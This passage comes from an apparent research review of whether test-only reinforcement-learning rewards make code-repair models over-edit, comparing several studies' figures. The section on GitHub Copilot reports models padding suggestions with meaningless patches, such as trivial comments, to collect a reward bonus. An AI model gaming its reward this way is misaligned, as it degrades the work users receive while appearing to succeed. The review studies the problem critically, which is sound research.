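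The three models over-edited even before Zhan and colleagues trained them with test-only rewards. The smallest changed 15 lines per task with a precision of 36%, and all three edited about two-thirds of the correct programs. These figures don't support the paper's claim that test-only rewards are "the root cause" of over-editing and of unneeded changes to correct code. The results fit well with a more modest statement elsewhere in the paper, that the reward raises pass rates without restraining unnecessary edits. The drops in precision and in the no-edit rate also show that the training made some kinds of over-editing worse.

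### Fewer minimal repairs

Ke and colleagues provide the best support for the strong claim. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, then tested them on 164 broken Python functions and 352 broken Verilog programs. They report how often a repair both passed and changed no more than the reference fix. Dividing this by the pass rate gives the share of working repairs that were no larger than the reference:

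| Model and language | Pass rate before and after test-only training | Working repairs no larger than the reference, before and after | The same share after training with an edit penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3B, Python | 54%, then 81% | 63%, then 43% | 86% |
| 7B, Python | 86%, then 90% | 70%, then 53% | 90% |
| 3B, Verilog | 46%, then 48% | 74%, then 39% | 71% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57%, then 68% | 64%, then 12% | 99% |

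The share fell in all four cases. The models in the last column were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, with a reward that differed only in the penalty. In three of the four cases the penalty raised the share well above its starting point, and in the fourth it prevented nearly all of the fall. These results are close to what the strong claim predicts, which is that edits grow under a test-only reward but not under the same training with a reward that also depends on the edit.

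After training, the 7-billion-parameter model's pass rate on Python rose by under 4 points, while its small working repairs fell from 61% of all answers to 47%. Some repairs that used to be small must therefore have become larger. Harder bugs invite larger edits, but repairing more of them can't explain this result. It could explain part of the change in the 3-billion-parameter model on Python, which passed far more often after training.

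The size of the reference fix is a strict limit, because a repair to a single-line bug exceeds it with just one unneeded line. But the result also holds with a looser limit. On Verilog, the share of the larger model's working repairs that were at most twice the size of the reference fix fell from 85% before training to 35% after.

Ke and colleagues also report how often at least one of ten answers is a working repair no larger than the reference. For the larger model on Python, this fell from 74% to 49%, barely above the 47% it achieved with a single answer. The model was apparently repairing each program the same way in nearly all of its answers.

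This suggests how edits could grow even if larger ones have no advantage. A test-only reward makes whichever passing repair the model already favours more common, and if that repair is large, the smaller alternatives disappear. Whether edits grow or shrink would then depend on the starting model and on chance, and some training runs should make edits smaller. Nobody has tested this explanation. A useful control would train several copies of the model with the same reward but different random seeds, to check whether edit size changes in the same direction each time.

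A difference in prompts may explain why Ke and colleagues found a larger effect than Zhan and colleagues. Zhan and colleagues told their models to make minimal edits throughout training. Ke and colleagues treat such an instruction as a separate method, so their test-only models presumably trained without it. The two studies also used different models, and the newer Qwen3.5 models may already have had a good deal of training on test results.

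### A comparison without a starting point

Zhu and colleagues also compared rewards for training Qwen3-4B-Instruct to repair programs with planted bugs, testing it on kinds of bugs not used in that training. The model passed 73.5% of the tasks with an excess edit distance of 0.189 when the reward depended only on correctness, compared with 78.2% and 0.050 when the reward also depended on edit size.

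The second reward gives a failed repair −0.2 and a working repair 0.1 minus its excess, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than a failure. Such a strict penalty unsurprisingly produces small edits. Zhu and colleagues don't report the same model's excess on the same test before training, so their results can't show whether the correctness-only reward made edits larger.

The untrained model's reported excess was 0.089 on a version of the test with exactly one bug per program. It would be misleading to compare this with 0.189 and conclude that the excess doubled, because the main test also includes programs with two bugs. Models trained with the same methods had a higher excess on the main test than on the one-bug version: 1.8 times as high for the model trained to imitate its own small repairs, 2.1 times for the one trained by reinforcement learning with the stricter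 reward, and about seven times for the one trained with DPO. These ratios are rough because each method also used different training programs for the two tests. Even the lowest ratio would put the untrained model's excess on the main test at about 0.16.

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the training with the stricter reward while adjusting only a tiny set of added parameters. This should have reduced the excess a little, but the model still ended at 0.166. The untrained model's excess was therefore probably at least that high, so any increase to 0.189 would have been small.

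The correctness-only run may also have taught the model very little, since its pass rate was the lowest of the four rewards compared. The run shows the weak claim, that a model trained on correctness alone still makes large edits. Running the untrained model once on the main test would show whether the strong claim, that this training makes edits larger, also holds.

### Editing code that is already correct

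The evidence that test-only training makes models worse is more consistent for correct code than for broken code. The no-edit rate fell by 4 to 11 points in all three models that Zhan and colleagues trained. They also tracked the smallest model during training, and its no-edit rate on a separate set of 200 correct programs fell from 30.8% to 20.5%.

A fair objection is that the prompt told the models to fix the bugs and labelled the code as buggy, so a model that changed something was doing as it was told. Zhan and colleagues therefore tried another prompt, which asked the model to check for bugs first and to return the code unchanged if it found none:

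| Model | No-edit rate before training | No-edit rate after test-only training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 68.3% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 71.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.5% | 67.9% |

All the models left correct code alone far more often with this fair wording, but the gap between the trained and starting models widened, which made the effect of training clearest here. The new wording more than halved the share of correct programs that the starting models edited. After test-only training, it reduced that share by only about 40% in the smallest model and 30% in the middle one.

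The extra edits were mostly harmless. After test-only training, all three models broke fewer correct programs than before, with the largest drop, from 18.7% to 11.4%, in the 9-billion-parameter model. One would expect this from a reward that penalizes breaking the code but not changing it. When the models changed a correct program, the average edit shrank from 3.8 lines to 2.6 for the 9-billion-parameter model but grew from 3.8 to 5.2 for the smallest model.

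The choice of training tasks is probably part of the explanation. Every program in the training set contained a bug, so a model that returned the code unchanged always failed. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that this kind of training gives agents their bias towards acting. The results on correct programs fit this suspicion. When the trained 9-billion-parameter model finished reasoning within its limit, it left the code unchanged only 1% of the time, compared with 18% for the starting model. It seems to have learned to keep looking until it found something to fix.

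Zhan and colleagues came close to testing this directly by adding 1,055 correct programs to the training set while keeping the test-only reward for the broken ones. After this training, the 4-billion-parameter model left 73.7% of correct programs unchanged under the original prompt, compared with 19.3% after ordinary test-only training. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the rates were 71.8% and 30.7%.

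The models' edits to broken programs also shrank, from 13.8 lines to 3.8 in the smaller model and from 11.9 to 5.9 in the larger. The pass rate fell by 4.5 points in the smaller model and 2.6 in the larger. The reward for repairing a broken program was the same as before, so a test-only reward on repair tasks doesn't lead to large edits if the rest of the training encourages the model to leave code alone.

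However, the reward for the correct programs also favoured changing fewer lines, and the model may have carried that preference over to broken programs. Rewarding the correct programs on tests alone would remove this confound. It would discourage only edits that break those programs, so the effect might be much weaker.

### A reward that pays for extra edits

Microsoft's experiment with GitHub Copilot shows that a reward can make a model add unnecessary edits. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot*, Microsoft's developers tried a bonus because they wanted more suggestions with several patches, each for one place in the code. One version added 0.1 to the reward for a good suggestion with two patches and 0.2 for one with three or more, and subtracted 0.1 for a suggestion with a single patch.

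The developers compared nine models trained with some form of the bonus with nine trained without it. The median number of edits per suggestion rose from 1.33 to 1.41, while the median acceptance rate on a test based on programmers' reactions fell from 34.4% to 30.7%. Some models had learned to add meaningless patches, such as trivial comments, to collect the bonus. The developers dropped the bonus. They make no statistical claims, because the models also differed in other ways.

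The bonus required a language model to judge the main part of the suggestion as good, but this did not prevent padding. This makes it plausible that a model would pad its edits if padding helped it pass tests. But a test-only reward doesn't directly reward extra patches, so the experiment doesn't show that such a reward would also lead to padding.

Reinforcement learning without the bonus did not increase the number of patches. The first version of the model averaged 1.32 patches per suggestion after supervised fine-tuning, and 1.29 and 1.30 after two rounds of reinforcement learning. The reward came from a language model and a set of rules rather than tests, and it penalised unwanted edits. The number of patches evidently depends more on what the reward measures than on the use of reinforcement learning.

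### Models that over-edited before this training became common

Several language models released before reinforcement learning from tests became a standard part of training also over-edit substantially, which suggests that test-only rewards are not the main cause. This kind of training became standard only around 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek published its R1 model.

Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is the clearest case of over-editing without this kind of reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues measured an excess of 0.213, higher than that of many newer models. Meta has said that it used supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO for post-training instead of more complex reinforcement learning. It did use tests to filter some of the code examples it trained on, and such a filter, like a test-only reward, doesn't measure edit size. But filtering examples has much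 less effect than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning, so something else probably caused Llama's over-editing.

GPT-4, released in 2023, is an even more striking case in Verilog. In tests by Ke and colleagues, it repaired 70% of the Verilog programs, but only about 3% of its working repairs were no larger than the reference, compared with 62% in Python. OpenAI has said that it trained GPT-4 with human feedback but has not published the full recipe, so this case is less certain. The case of Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 2024, which had an excess of 0.278, is also less certain.

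DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison, because V3 and R1 started from the same pretrained model and R1 had far more reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues measured an excess of 0.201 for V3 and 0.232 for R1. R1's excess is larger, as the strong claim predicts, but the difference is small compared with V3's excess. V3 was also influenced by this training, since DeepSeek used test results as a reward for some programming problems and trained V3 partly on reasoning from an R1 model.

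The trend since then gives the explanation little support. Leading labs have presumably done more reinforcement learning on code with each generation, yet the excess fell steadily in Anthropic's Sonnet models while it rose in DeepSeek's. Goel and colleagues found that more successful models tended to write more unneeded code on long tasks, which fits the explanation, but there were clear exceptions.

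Companies may also have stopped using rewards that depend only on tests. Published training methods for program repair already include alternatives. *BOOSTAPR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores patches on whether they apply and how many tests they pass, then subtracts a penalty for large edits. The paper doesn't report whether the penalty made patches smaller. If Anthropic added something similar between Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4.6, its models could have begun to rewrite less code unnecessarily, even though test-only rewards encourage the opposite.

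The controlled experiments have a related problem, because none of them started from a freshly pretrained model that had never been trained with a test-based reward. The Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models that Zhan and colleagues used were finished products from early 2026, and their developers may already have trained them on test results. That earlier training could account for part of the over-editing in the "before" figures, and more of it might add little. Qwen2.5-Coder, from 2024, is less likely to have this problem, and it showed the largest effect. Even so, 30% of the 7-billion-parameter model's working Python repairs were larger than the reference before Ke and colleagues trained it, compared with 47% afterwards, so by that measure more than half of its over-editing was present before their training.
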